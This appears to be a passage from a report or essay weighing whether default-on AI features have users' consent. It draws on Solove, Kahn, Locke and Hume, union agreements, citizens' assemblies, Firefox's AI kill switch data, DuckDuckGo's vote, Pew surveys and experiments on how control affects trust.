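The legal scholar Daniel Solove gives one explanation of why personal opt-outs do so little. His paper *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) uses the term "privacy self-management" for the usual legal approach, which gives people rights over their data and lets them weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves. Under this approach, their consent makes almost any use of the data legitimate.

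Solove argues that research on how people make decisions has undermined this approach, and that even a careful person would struggle with it. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each separately. Much of the harm comes later, when different organisations combine pieces of information that seemed harmless alone. People also cannot weigh a use of their data without knowing what other uses may follow. Someone who lets an AI assistant read their inbox today would have to guess what the company's models could infer from it in five years. Solove adds that privacy has benefits and drawbacks for more people than the one who decides, so somebody has to assess them together.

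Solove doesn't conclude that individual consent is worthless. The "consent dilemma" of his title is that consent is often not meaningful, but paternalistic rules deny people a choice even more directly. In a later summary, he recommends accepting that people can manage their privacy only selectively, paying more attention to later uses of data, and writing more rules about which uses are acceptable. His argument supports some collective rules about what AI features may do with data, but it does not address Hidde's worry about electricity.

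The economist Alfred Kahn's argument is wider, because it applies even when everyone decides sensibly and with full information. His 1966 essay on the "tyranny of small decisions" discussed the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, a story retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it ran in all weathers. People took cars, planes or buses when they could, the railway lost money, and in 1959 it closed the line, to the commuters' dismay. Each had decided only how to travel that day, not whether Ithaca should have a train. Kahn wrote that if a hundred customers each choose something, it does not follow that they "would have voted for that outcome".

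Something similar could happen to email. Each recipient who reads a summary saves a minute. If enough of them do this, people may start writing their emails for the summarising software, and Nadia may find that hardly anyone reads a whole message any more. Nobody would have chosen this, and the recipients might regret it too.

Kahn's argument shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that people would have voted against it. The commuters' dismay is weak evidence that they would have paid enough to keep the train running, and people who complain about AI summaries may likewise value the time they save more than what they lose. But individual choices reveal even less about what people want when AI is on by default, because the company made the large decision first and left its customers only the small one of whether to put up with it. One way to find out what they want is to put the large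 decision to them.

### Letting a group decide

People who find personal opt-outs inadequate look for legitimacy in decisions by bodies that can act for a whole group. A legislature can set rules for all email providers. A school board can keep chatbots out of classrooms, as some American boards have done, and voters can turn down a data centre. At work, that body is usually a union.

A personal off switch would not have helped reporters at the American news company Politico, because the AI tools they objected to published material under Politico's name. One produced live summaries of political events in 2024, including the Democratic National Convention, and the other generated policy reports for subscribers. The journalists' contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice, negotiate and keep humans in charge when it introduced such tools. Their union began filing complaints in August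 2024, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced that neither would return. NewsGuild is the journalists' own union, but Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) also reported that management had dismantled the tools. The contract did not ban AI, so Politico could have introduced better tools by following it.

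Unions can also help introduce AI. In 2025 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, reached an agreement on AI with a group of unions representing about 62,000 of its employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and discuss them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. Under the agreement, a task force of five managers and five union representatives will oversee AI projects across the organisation, and more than 3,500 local teams of staff will look for problems that AI might solve.

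The two sides disagreed most about how early workers should be involved. The unions wanted a say as soon as someone identified a problem for AI to solve. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because of confidentiality and because so many parts of Kaiser choose their own technology. The task force can share information, discuss concerns and make recommendations, but it has no veto. Kochan had presented both sides with a framework for involving workers before the talks, so the researchers' praise for the agreement deserves some caution.

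Most workers have nothing like this. Unions represented 11.2 percent of American workers in 2025, according to Axios, and 1.1 percent in finance. Having a union may not be enough. Harvard rejected the AI terms that one union proposed, and Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keeps the university's right to use AI "in its sole discretion", though the union may raise concerns at a committee.

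A union also represents only its members. If Paul's union negotiated rules for email summaries, it might not consider the people who write to Paul from outside, and Nadia's mother would have no vote. Only a public body can represent all these people. One option is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public study an issue and recommend policies. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent one on AI in Britain.

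French-speaking Switzerland held such an assembly in November 2025. Forty residents spent four days hearing from experts and agreeing on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work. In the preamble to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the members urged that everyone keep the choice of whether to use AI. So a collective body that could have recommended something else asked for individual choice as well. Its proposals are not binding, however, and the Swiss authorities may ignore them.

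### Willing users and imperfect representatives

Collective refusal can take AI away from people who want it. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that 57 percent of American workers surveyed in August 2025 saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat. That question was about technology in general, but Kaiser's union leaders were divided on AI itself, and some already used it at work. A rule against email summaries would hurt a person with dyslexia who relies on them, in order to protect senders who may not care about being summarized.

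Defenders of collective decisions can reply that when Paul's and Nadia's wishes conflict, leaving the choice to Paul overrides Nadia, just as a ban overrides Paul. A group could also choose something milder than a ban, such as forbidding email providers to train models on incoming messages or requiring them to let senders mark messages as not for AI. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting already lets one person block Meta AI for a whole conversation.

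This reply is convincing only for features that affect other people. If a worker uses AI to check the spelling of private notes on her own computer, the union has no conflict to settle, and a rule against it would just be interference. The case for collective refusal is therefore only as strong as the evidence of harm to others, which is thin for many AI features.

The other objection is that the bodies may represent their members poorly. Members of the 91-year-old United Auto Workers have directly elected their top officers only twice, after voting in 2021 to change the system, according to Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026). Governments also often fail to offer voters the right large decisions, because of special interests or lack of foresight, according to Living Economics' explanation of Kahn's essay.

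The Swiss organisers invited people at 7,000 random addresses, but only 734 answered their questionnaire and 177 were willing and available to attend. These volunteers were more likely to have degrees than the other people who answered, and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers corrected some of this when they drew the final 40, at least on education, but they could not correct for an interest in AI, which may have led people to volunteer. Self-selection is probably a bigger problem in open consultations, such as the state programme described in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), which was open to every resident.

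Defenders of these bodies can fairly compare them with the companies that would otherwise decide. The auto workers changed their voting rules and could have removed their president, but Gmail users can do neither at Google. Companies do have reasons to please their users, and they often know more than a union leader about what people click on. But they have much less reason to please Nadia's mother, who is not their customer. The comparison best supports bodies whose members can remove their leaders and reopen a decision that turns out badly. It gives little support to a permanent ban by officials whom nobody can vote out.

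### Permission from the group, harm to outsiders

A default-on feature can be acceptable under this view. Suppose Kaiser's task force recommended software that drafts notes from nurses' conversations with patients, and the unions and managers agreed to turn it on everywhere after a trial. Individual nurses would not have opted in, but their representatives would have agreed after hearing about the risks, and that could make the default legitimate for the staff. Patients would still need their own protection because they had no part in the agreement.

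On this view, a feature can be unacceptable even if it asks its user first. Microsoft's Recall is opt-in for the computer's owner, but not for the friends whose messages it may save. People who care mainly about the owner's choice will find little wrong with this, while those who worry about outsiders will want a rule that protects the friends or a product that doesn't save their messages. A deepfake tool is an even clearer case, because its user's consent doesn't protect the victim.

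Permission from a group has limits too. A majority could vote to scan the faces of a minority, but the vote would not make it right. Collective decisions therefore also require rights that the group cannot vote away, including some of the protections that personal opt-outs are supposed to provide.

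## Does using a default feature amount to consent?

Google cites its billions of users as a sign that people want AI answers, and other defenders of default-on AI point out how few people turn it off or leave. Both arguments assume that people can agree to something by going along with it. Philosophers argued about this idea, called tacit consent, long before software existed, because governments relied on it too.

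### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people who had never promised to obey their government should still obey it, because anyone who enjoys part of its territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether by owning land, lodging there for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway". People who had consented only tacitly could withdraw by giving up their land and moving to another country. An email provider could similarly argue that people accept its AI summaries when they keep using their inbox, since they can close the account.

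David Hume rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. In his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is not free to leave. Saying that the peasant consents, he wrote, is like saying that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, although others carried him aboard in his sleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

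Hume argued that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, because he cannot leave. Automatic updates often add AI features that users didn't choose either. A searcher who dislikes AI Overviews can easily go elsewhere, but an employee may find it much harder to avoid AI in workplace software. Even users who could easily leave haven't clearly consented by staying, since they may not know what they would be agreeing to or that they are allowed to leave.

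In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons explains when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. Simmons argues that the members have consented because they knew the chairman was asking for their agreement, had time and an easy way to object, and would not have suffered badly for objecting. European data protection law is stricter and doesn't accept silence or a pre-ticked box as consent.

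AI Overviews fail Simmons's test because Google gives searchers no way to object within the product. Apple Intelligence does better because one toggle turns everything off, but many owners may never have noticed that an update turned it on. Firefox's master switch, which Mozilla announced and built for people who object to AI, comes closer to the chairman's question than almost anything else on the market. The number of Firefox users who have used it is therefore some of the best evidence on tacit consent to AI features.

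### The pull of the preset option

People can keep a feature they don't want even when objecting is easy, because of the default effect. In the largest review of this effect, *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. Each study compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. On average, presetting an option shifted choices toward it by 0.68 standard deviations. If people are about evenly divided on a choice, a shift of that size means roughly 37 percent would end up with the option when they must ask for it, and 63 percent when they must refuse it.

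The size of the effect varied a lot between studies. Defaults had more influence on consumer choices than on environmental ones. They also worked better when people took the preset option as a recommendation or felt they already had it. Both could apply to AI features. People may assume that Microsoft put a Copilot button in Word because it is useful, and after a few months they may come to see it as part of Word.

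The default effect doesn't prove that people who keep a feature object to it. Many may have noticed it, found it harmless and left it on, much as Simmons's board members did. But if the company had shipped the same feature switched off, far fewer people would be using it, and the company could have cited that low number as proof that nobody wanted it. Usage figures for a default-on feature therefore partly reflect the company's decision to turn it on.

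### What Firefox users did with their switch

Enzor-DeMeo became Mozilla's chief executive on 16 December 2025 and announced that Firefox would become "a modern AI browser", according to PPC Land. Many Firefox users were furious, and some said in the comments under GamingOnLinux's *Firefox dev clarifies there will be an AI 'kill switch'* (2025) that they had already moved to LibreWolf or Floorp, two browsers built from Firefox's code. Enzor-DeMeo replied on Reddit within days that Firefox had to work for almost everyone, including "people who never change a default setting", and promised a "real kill switch" in the first quarter of 2026. Jake Archibald, who works with web developers at Mozilla, added that all the AI features would also be opt-in. He conceded that people might disagree about what "opt-in" meant, and asked whether a new toolbar button would count.

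Mozilla added AI controls to its desktop browser in Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features that users could then manage individually: web page translation, image descriptions in PF files, suggested tab groups, previews that summarise a link before the user opens it, and a sidebar chatbot. A master switch labelled "Block AI enhancements" turns off all five and hides the pop-ups that promote them.

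Users can also block everything and then bring back one feature, such as translation. The switch doesn't cover older machine learning that ranks or classifies things, browser extensions that use outside AI services, or anything a website does. One user who had blocked everything complained on Mozilla's forum that AI Overviews were still appearing on Google.

Few people used the switch. In June 2026 Enzor-DeMeo told the technology site CNET that about 1 percent of users had turned AI off entirely and another 3 percent had turned off particular features. He repeated the figures in his August essay, writing that "almost nobody used it". The Next Web reports about 200 million monthly users, so these shares would be about two million and six million people.

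The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* concluded that people wanted the option but didn't want to use it, and that most of those who asked for a switch either hadn't followed through or had found some features worth keeping. The figures don't support this, because the people who complained in December and the people who left the switch alone may be almost entirely different groups. The two million people who flipped the switch far outnumber those who posted angry comments, so every angry commenter could be among them.

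The site also wrote that the remaining users had "left everything on", which misdescribes how Firefox works. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* lists three settings for each feature. "Blocked" hides it, "Enabled" means the user has opted in, and "Available" means the user can see and use it. A forum user explained to critics that "Available" is the default, and that Firefox then offers a feature at a relevant moment and asks permission before running it. Until then, the browser hasn't downloaded the AI models. If this is right, someone who never opened the settings page may have used no AI in Firefox. Putting up with occasional offers of AI takes much less tolerance than letting software summarise private email.

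In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, the Firefox product manager stef asked for comments on an early version of the controls. Users who replied disagreed about whether the browser's AI features were "opt-in". One called the "Available" setting about as bad as "Enabled", because the browser interrupts people with suggestions when they group their tabs. Another wanted Mozilla to leave everything off and provide a button to turn it on. The two sides were mostly arguing about different kinds of refusal. Asking permission before a feature runs should satisfy people who are worried about their data, but not people who don't want to see AI in their browser.

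### Who the 1 percent leaves out

Firefox sends Mozilla usage data, known as telemetry, unless users turn it off. According to Mozilla's *Data Collection*, they can do so during setup or later in the settings. A forum user who blocked Firefox's AI features said that technically skilled users often disable telemetry, so Mozilla doesn't "see us in their statistics". This user deliberately left it on, hoping Mozilla would drop the AI features once it saw 80 percent or more of its users blocking them.

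These missing users probably dislike AI more than average, because people who turn off data collection tend to care about privacy and know how to change their settings. But counting them is unlikely to change the result much. If one Firefox user in ten had disabled telemetry, and one in five of those had blocked all AI (twenty times the reported rate), the true share of users who turned AI off would be about 3 percent instead of 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be much more extreme for a majority of users to have turned AI off.

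Counting phone users may matter more. Mozilla announced the switch for its desktop browser, and its help page still describes the panel as a desktop feature, but PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the 1 percent figure covered mobile and desktop users together. If Mozilla divided by all its users, including those on phones without the panel, the rate among people who could use the switch would be higher. If half of the users were on phones, for instance, it would be 2 percent.

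The figures also leave out people who refused in other ways. Users who moved to another browser in December left before there was a switch to turn the features off, and some of those who stayed had already disabled them on a hidden configuration page. One person in the forum thread said that Firefox had lost them after 21 years, while another said that the new controls had made it their preferred browser. Nobody outside Mozilla can tell how many people reacted in either way.

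Even with generous corrections, only a small minority of Firefox users objected strongly enough to look for the switch. This is good evidence that most people tolerate optional AI tools that run only with permission, at least when they can turn them off in the browser's settings, but much weaker evidence about AI that runs automatically. Enzor-DeMeo himself warned against concluding that people love AI.

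### A vote, and a survey of the whole country

DuckDuckGo's public vote on AI in January 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. It closed after ten days with 175,354 votes, 90 percent of them for "No AI", according to a copy of the results that audience_mem posted in *DuckDuckGo's Public Vote Shows 90% Opposition to AI Integration in Search*. TechSpot reported that these voters wanted no AI features at all, but a yes-or-no ballot cannot show that.

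How people found the vote matters more than its wording. To run some tests before the launch, DuckDuckGo had hidden a link to the vote behind the logo on its AI-free search page. In *Duck Tales*, the company's interview series with its staff, brand director Mary McGee recalls that after someone shared the link on Bluesky, about 10,000 people voted within an hour or two. By the official launch the following Monday, almost 50,000 had voted without any promotion. So the earliest voters were largely people who used a search page without AI or followed someone who did.

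The share of votes against AI fell as more people heard about the vote. It was about 93 percent for the first 85,000 votes and 90 percent overall, so it must have been about 87 percent for the later votes. That is still a large majority, but people who don't care about AI had little reason to vote.

DuckDuckGo has its own evidence that many of its users like AI answers. In DuckDuckGo's *Duck Tales* (2026), recorded before the vote, the product manager Ewa Sobula said that Search Assist, the feature that writes these answers, appeared on roughly a quarter of searches and had been among the highest-rated parts of the search engine. She added that DuckDuckGo doesn't track its users, so it relies on people who choose to click thumbs up or thumbs down. Like the vote, those ratings come only from people who chose to respond, but they also exclude anyone who had turned the answers off.

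A random sample avoids most of this problem. The non-partisan Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, reported that 49 percent used AI chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. Part of the rise may be because Pew asked the question only of people who had heard of chatbots in 2024. About a quarter of adults used one every day.

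More people said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results than said they use chatbots. Sixty percent read the summaries, 30 percent did not and 10 percent weren't sure, so at least 11 percent of adults must read AI summaries without using chatbots. This is what one would expect if many people use AI only because it is in front of them. But the fact that people read the summaries doesn't show that they want them, since Pew did not ask whether they would have turned them off. It is also hard to see how the 10 percent who weren't sure could have agreed to summaries when they don't know whether they have read any.

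Defaults don't always produce use, however. Only 17 percent of adults used Microsoft's Copilot and 14 percent used Meta AI, although both are built into products people already use. By comparison, 44 percent used ChatGPT, which most people have to seek out. People evidently find a button easier to ignore than a paragraph of text above their search results. That supports the companies' claim that an unused button does little harm, and also suggests that ignoring the button is weak evidence of approval.

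People who use AI do not necessarily approve of it either. Two thirds of adults under 30 used chatbots, and 48 percent of that age group expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Both shares were the highest of any age group. Some may use chatbots because their classmates and colleagues do, and others may find AI useful for themselves but bad for society.

Pew also asked people who never use chatbots why they don't. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 60 percent gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54 percent worried about what would happen to their personal information and 45 percent did not trust chatbots to be accurate. Only 29 percent gave not knowing how to use one as a major reason. Two thirds of these non-users, or about a third of all American adults, thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and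 40 percent of non-users said they were "not at all" likely to.

According to the argument from discovery, companies should turn AI on because people would otherwise miss it. This fits the 29 percent (about 15 percent of all adults) fairly well, but not the others, most of whom know about chatbots and have decided against them. A company that turns AI on for everyone will reach both groups, and its usage figures won't show which group a new user came from.

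### An experiment that would settle more

None of this evidence shows how many people who leave an AI feature on would have refused it if asked, but an experiment could. Suppose a company randomly divides 3,000 new users into three equal groups. The first group gets an AI email summary feature switched off, the second gets it switched on, and the third must answer yes or no to it before reading any email. The results below are invented, but the number who turn the feature off, 40 of 1,000, matches the 4 percent of Firefox users who blocked some or all AI.

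| Group of 1,000 people | Summaries on | Summaries off |
|---|---|---|
| Given the feature off | 200 | 800 |
| Given the feature on | 960 | 40 |
| Made to choose | 450 | 550 |

Random assignment should make the three groups alike apart from small chance differences. So of every 1,000 people, 200 want summaries enough to turn them on, and 40 dislike them enough to turn them off. The remaining 760, or 76 percent, keep whatever default the company sets.

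The third group, which had to choose, shows how those 760 people would have answered. In that group, 450 people say yes. Of these, 200 would have turned the feature on anyway, so the other 250 must be default-followers. The remaining 510 default-followers would have refused. So in the group that received the feature switched on, more than half of the 960 people who kept it would have said no if asked. The company would see only 40 refusals, although 550 people would have refused if asked.

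The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Anyone who would turn the feature on by themselves would also say yes when asked, and anyone who would turn it off would say no.
- Nobody does the opposite of whatever the company chose, turning on a feature that is off but turning off the same feature when it is on. Up to 40 people could behave like this, which would raise the number of default-followers from 760 to at most 800.
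- The question is clear and neutral, and being asked doesn't change what people want.

The last assumption is the weakest. People in a hurry may say no just to get to their inbox, or yes if that button is bigger. Some of the 510 might hardly care and would have been happy with the summaries a week later. Although they would have refused, it would be an exaggeration to say that the company had forced something on all of them.

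The number of people who keep the feature but would have refused it is the 960 who keep it minus the number who say yes when asked. The number who turn it on when it starts off, 200 here, does not affect this result. If 900 people had said yes, only 60 would have kept a feature they would have refused. So a company that knows only that 4 percent of its users turned a feature off, as Mozilla does, cannot tell whether nearly all of its users would have agreed to it or fewer than half.

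Researchers have run real tests of this kind on other subjects. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42 percent agreed when they had to opt in, 82 percent remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79 percent said yes when they had to choose with no default. The gap between the last two figures suggests that only about 3 people in 100 would have been donors by default against their wishes. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues found that when a company made new employees say yes or no to a retirement savings plan, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up. In both cases most people wanted to take part and just needed prompting, which is what defenders of default-on AI believe about their features.

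In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask for permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could track anyone who had not found and used a setting to limit it, and most people had not used it. Estimates of how many people agreed once apps had to ask varied widely, but most were below half. This was not a randomised experiment, and Apple's use of the word "track" may have encouraged people to refuse. Even so, millions of people who had left tracking on apparently refused it when asked.

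Some AI features probably resemble organ donation and others tracking. No maker appears to have published a test that would show which are which. Software companies could easily run one, since they routinely test different versions of their products on random groups of users. A user on Mozilla's forum suggested showing new users the Firefox switch during set-up, which would be close to what the third group in the experiment was given.

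With the invented results, a company that cared only about giving as many people as possible what they would have chosen should leave the summaries off. Turning them on gives 510 people in every 1,000 something they would have refused, while leaving them off denies 250 people something they would have accepted. The two mistakes would be equally common if 580 people in every 1,000 said yes, and above that number the company should turn the summaries on. This comparison treats both mistakes as equally bad, but an unwanted feature is worse if it reads people's private messages than if it waits for someone to press a button. The company can avoid both mistakes by asking each person once.

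## Does being able to switch AI off raise trust?

A company that lets people refuse AI may gain their trust as well as their consent. Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, thinks that trust "starts with control". Almost nobody uses the AI off switch his company added to Firefox, so if he is right, having the option can make people trust a product more even if they never use it.

Trusting a firm is different from trusting its AI features. People who trust a firm expect it to respect their refusals and look after their private messages. People who trust a feature rely on its output, for example by acting on an email summary without opening the message. An off switch might reasonably improve someone's opinion of the firm, because the firm has given up some power over its users, but it doesn't make the summaries more accurate. Both kinds of trust can be undeserved, if the firm misuses the messages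 or the summaries are wrong.

### What the polls measure

Much of the polling on this subject comes from Pew, which recruits its American panel by randomly sampling home addresses. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on control over AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked about confidence in companies in the same survey that covered AI search summaries. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) has the latest figures on how people feel about AI in general. The table shortens Pew's questions. Each survey has a margin of error of less than two percentage points.

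| Survey dates | Adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | How much control do you have in whether AI is used in your life? | 57% not too much or none, 30% some, 13% quite a bit or a great deal |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | Are you comfortable with that control, or would you like more? | 61% more, 17% comfortable, 21% not sure |
| 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% not too much or none |
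| 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Will more use of AI make your personal information more or less secure? | 71% less, 3% more |
| 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right pace |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |

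The questions about control cover much more than consumer software, so someone who wants more control may be thinking of a bank or an employer. In the same survey, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), 57 percent said they would feel more negative about applying for a loan if an AI program made the decision, and a setting in an email account would not change that. Most people still accepted some use of AI, with 73 percent willing to let it help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

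Some people may want AI to be under human control without having to exercise that control themselves. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans were open to AI for tasks ranging from scheduling to diagnosis, but generally wanted humans to review its work. A patient who wants this is relying on a doctor's review rather than on being able to switch the AI off.

People who feel they have little control over AI aren't necessarily more likely to want more control. Among adults aged 65 and over, 74 percent felt they had little or no control, compared with 42 percent of those under 30, yet 59 percent of both groups wanted more. Knowing a lot about AI may not make people feel much more in control either. Few AI experts said they had a great deal or quite a bit of control over AI in their own lives, according to Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in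 daily life* (2025).

People's wish for control over AI does not seem to be simply a sign of distrust, because the two moved in opposite directions between August 2024 and June 2025. The share of Americans who wanted more control rose from 55 to 61 percent, while the share who thought AI would never reach a point where they would trust it with important decisions for them fell from 63 to 54 percent. Most of that drop moved to "not sure", so it reflects growing uncertainty more than growing trust.

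Confidence in companies was about as low in February 2026 as in August 2024, although many more people were using chatbots by then. There was no real gap between the parties in 2024, but by 2026, 65 percent of Democrats expressed little or no confidence, compared with 53 percent of Republicans. An off switch would probably do little to close this partisan gap. The survey also couldn't have detected any effect of Firefox's master switch, because Mozilla released it the day after Pew finished interviewing.

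Feeling in control of AI does not necessarily make people less worried about it. In June 2025, young adults felt more in control than any other age group. A year later, 55 percent of them were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 47 percent and a majority for the first time. One reason may be that 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a concern that turning off Copilot does not address.

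Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Across all 25 countries, the median share of adults who were more concerned than excited was 34 percent, compared with 50 percent in the United States and 16 percent in South Korea. Findings about American attitudes may therefore not apply to a product's users in other countries.

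*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 people in the United Kingdom. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72 percent chose laws and regulation. These are forms of collective rather than individual control, and people are not always good at predicting how they will feel.

None of these polls tests whether control produces trust, because the pollsters did not give anyone control. People who want more control may also distrust AI companies, but the distrust could be why they want control, and getting it would not necessarily make them trust the companies. To find out whether control changes trust, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others.

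### What experiments have found

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Participants predicted students' test scores, with a bonus for accuracy, and could choose to use forecasts from a statistical model that they had been told was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them a little. People were about as likely to choose the model when they could move a forecast by two percentile points as when they could move it by ten.

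People who could adjust the model's output also thought better of the model, so a little control did raise trust in the feature. But everyone in the experiment could refuse the model, so the gain came from also being able to change its output. For email summaries, the closest equivalent would be letting users edit a summary or choose its length, which most off switches do not allow. The experiment did not test trust in a firm, because no firm was involved.

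Later research with AI tools has given mixed results. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compared three versions of a tool that helps people manage their medicines, and reported that the fully automatic version interrupted people less but scored lowest on trust and autonomy. That version's average satisfaction score was 3.22, against 4.06 and 4.31 for the other two. The statistics imply that only about 32 people took part.

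More control is not always better. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared AI agents that could never act on their own, agents that always could, and agents whose freedom to act depended on the risk. People trusted the risk-dependent agent more than the one with no freedom (coefficient 0.49) and had fewer privacy worries about it (−0.79). Perhaps people want to make high-stakes decisions themselves and would rather not be asked about the rest.

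Control made no measurable difference to trust in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025), which compared healthcare experts who adjusted an AI model's training data themselves with others who left this to an automated process. Trust rose slightly in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.896), even though the experts who adjusted the data themselves ended up with a better model.

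Control can even reduce trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people whose only role was to correct a system's mistakes could underrate its accuracy and trust it less, perhaps because looking for errors made the errors more memorable. People who felt their feedback changed nothing could become more frustrated than if they had never had a say. A company that adds an AI switch and then ignores users' choices after an update may therefore do worse than one that never offered a switch.

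### Asking permission and honouring a choice

People may be less willing to accept an AI assistant's help when it offers than when they ask for it, even if they can decline the offer. In Harari and Amir's *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), 571 American workers imagined preparing a presentation with an AI tool in PowerPoint. Some imagined asking the tool for help, others imagined that it offered help and waited for an answer, and others imagined that it produced a draft without being asked. Compared with workers who asked for help, those in the other two groups felt more strongly that their competence was in doubt. On average they were also less willing to accept the help, by about 0.36 standard deviations when the tool offered it and 0.24 when the tool produced a draft unasked.

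Asking permission did not make the unrequested help less threatening. An earlier experiment with 761 workers also found that AI help people hadn't asked for made them feel more threatened and less willing to accept it. Nobody used a real assistant in either experiment, and Harari and Amir measured threat and willingness, not trust in the maker. Still, the result suggests that Firefox's offers of AI features could put people off even though the browser asks before running anything, and that a switch to stop the offers might help more than a permission box.

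Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI chatbot, then assigned them a partner at random. Among the 944 people in the main analysis, those who got the partner they had chosen rated the conversation more highly, but only when that partner was an AI. The effects were small (standardised coefficients of 0.12 for empathy and up to 0.20 for wanting to continue). The chatbot was no more empathetic towards the people who had chosen it, judging by another AI model's ratings of the transcripts.

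Shi and colleagues gave everyone in the experiment a choice, so their results can't show whether having a choice improves people's experience of AI. The people who chose the chatbot thought better of AI before they started, which may explain their higher ratings. They might have given the same ratings if nobody had asked them what they wanted. To test this, Shi and colleagues would have needed a group that was given a chatbot without being asked first.

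Another of their results favours companies that turn AI on by default. Of the people who talked to the chatbot, 70.1 percent said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who talked to a human. The conversation made AI more popular even among people who had asked for a human. Trying something they didn't ask for can win people over, as the argument from discovery predicts. But the people in the experiment had agreed to take part, knew which kind of partner they had, and were done after five minutes.

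### Trust that is felt but not deserved

Feeling in control can lead people to take greater risks. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked students personal questions. In one experiment, they told some students that they would publish their profile on a university website, and others that they would publish a random half of the profiles. Students who faced the random draw revealed less, although strangers were less likely to see their answers. Across the experiments, people who felt more in control of publication disclosed more. The researchers called this a paradox, because people may reveal so much more that they end up more exposed.

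A switch could raise trust in both the firm and the feature while making users worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of an email provider's 100 users let its AI assistant read messages about their health. The provider adds a switch that hides the assistant's summaries, but the provider still stores the messages and trains on them. The switch reassures people, and 60 of them now let the assistant read those messages. As a result, 20 more people have exposed their health information, and none of the 60 is better protected than before.

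People often misunderstand what a setting does, as many Android users did with "Gemini Apps Activity". Turning a feature off may also not be permanent, as Beignon and colleagues found with an AI feature in Google Play, the Android app store. Anyone who turned that feature off and assumed it would stay off was trusting Google more than the setting justified.

A switch deserves trust if it does what people think it does, stops the data processing as well as hiding the features, and stays set after updates. Outsiders should also be able to check this. Firefox's code is public, so a programmer can see what the browser does after a user blocks its AI features. Nobody outside Google can inspect its servers this way, so Gmail users have to take the company's word or rely on regulators.

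Business customers seem to want this more demanding kind of control. The pollster writing for the Foundation for American Innovation reports that 86 percent of business owners and executives thought full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. Nearly all wanted AI providers to disclose how they use customers' data to improve their systems. A large company can negotiate for such terms, but someone with a free email account can usually only accept what the provider offers or leave.

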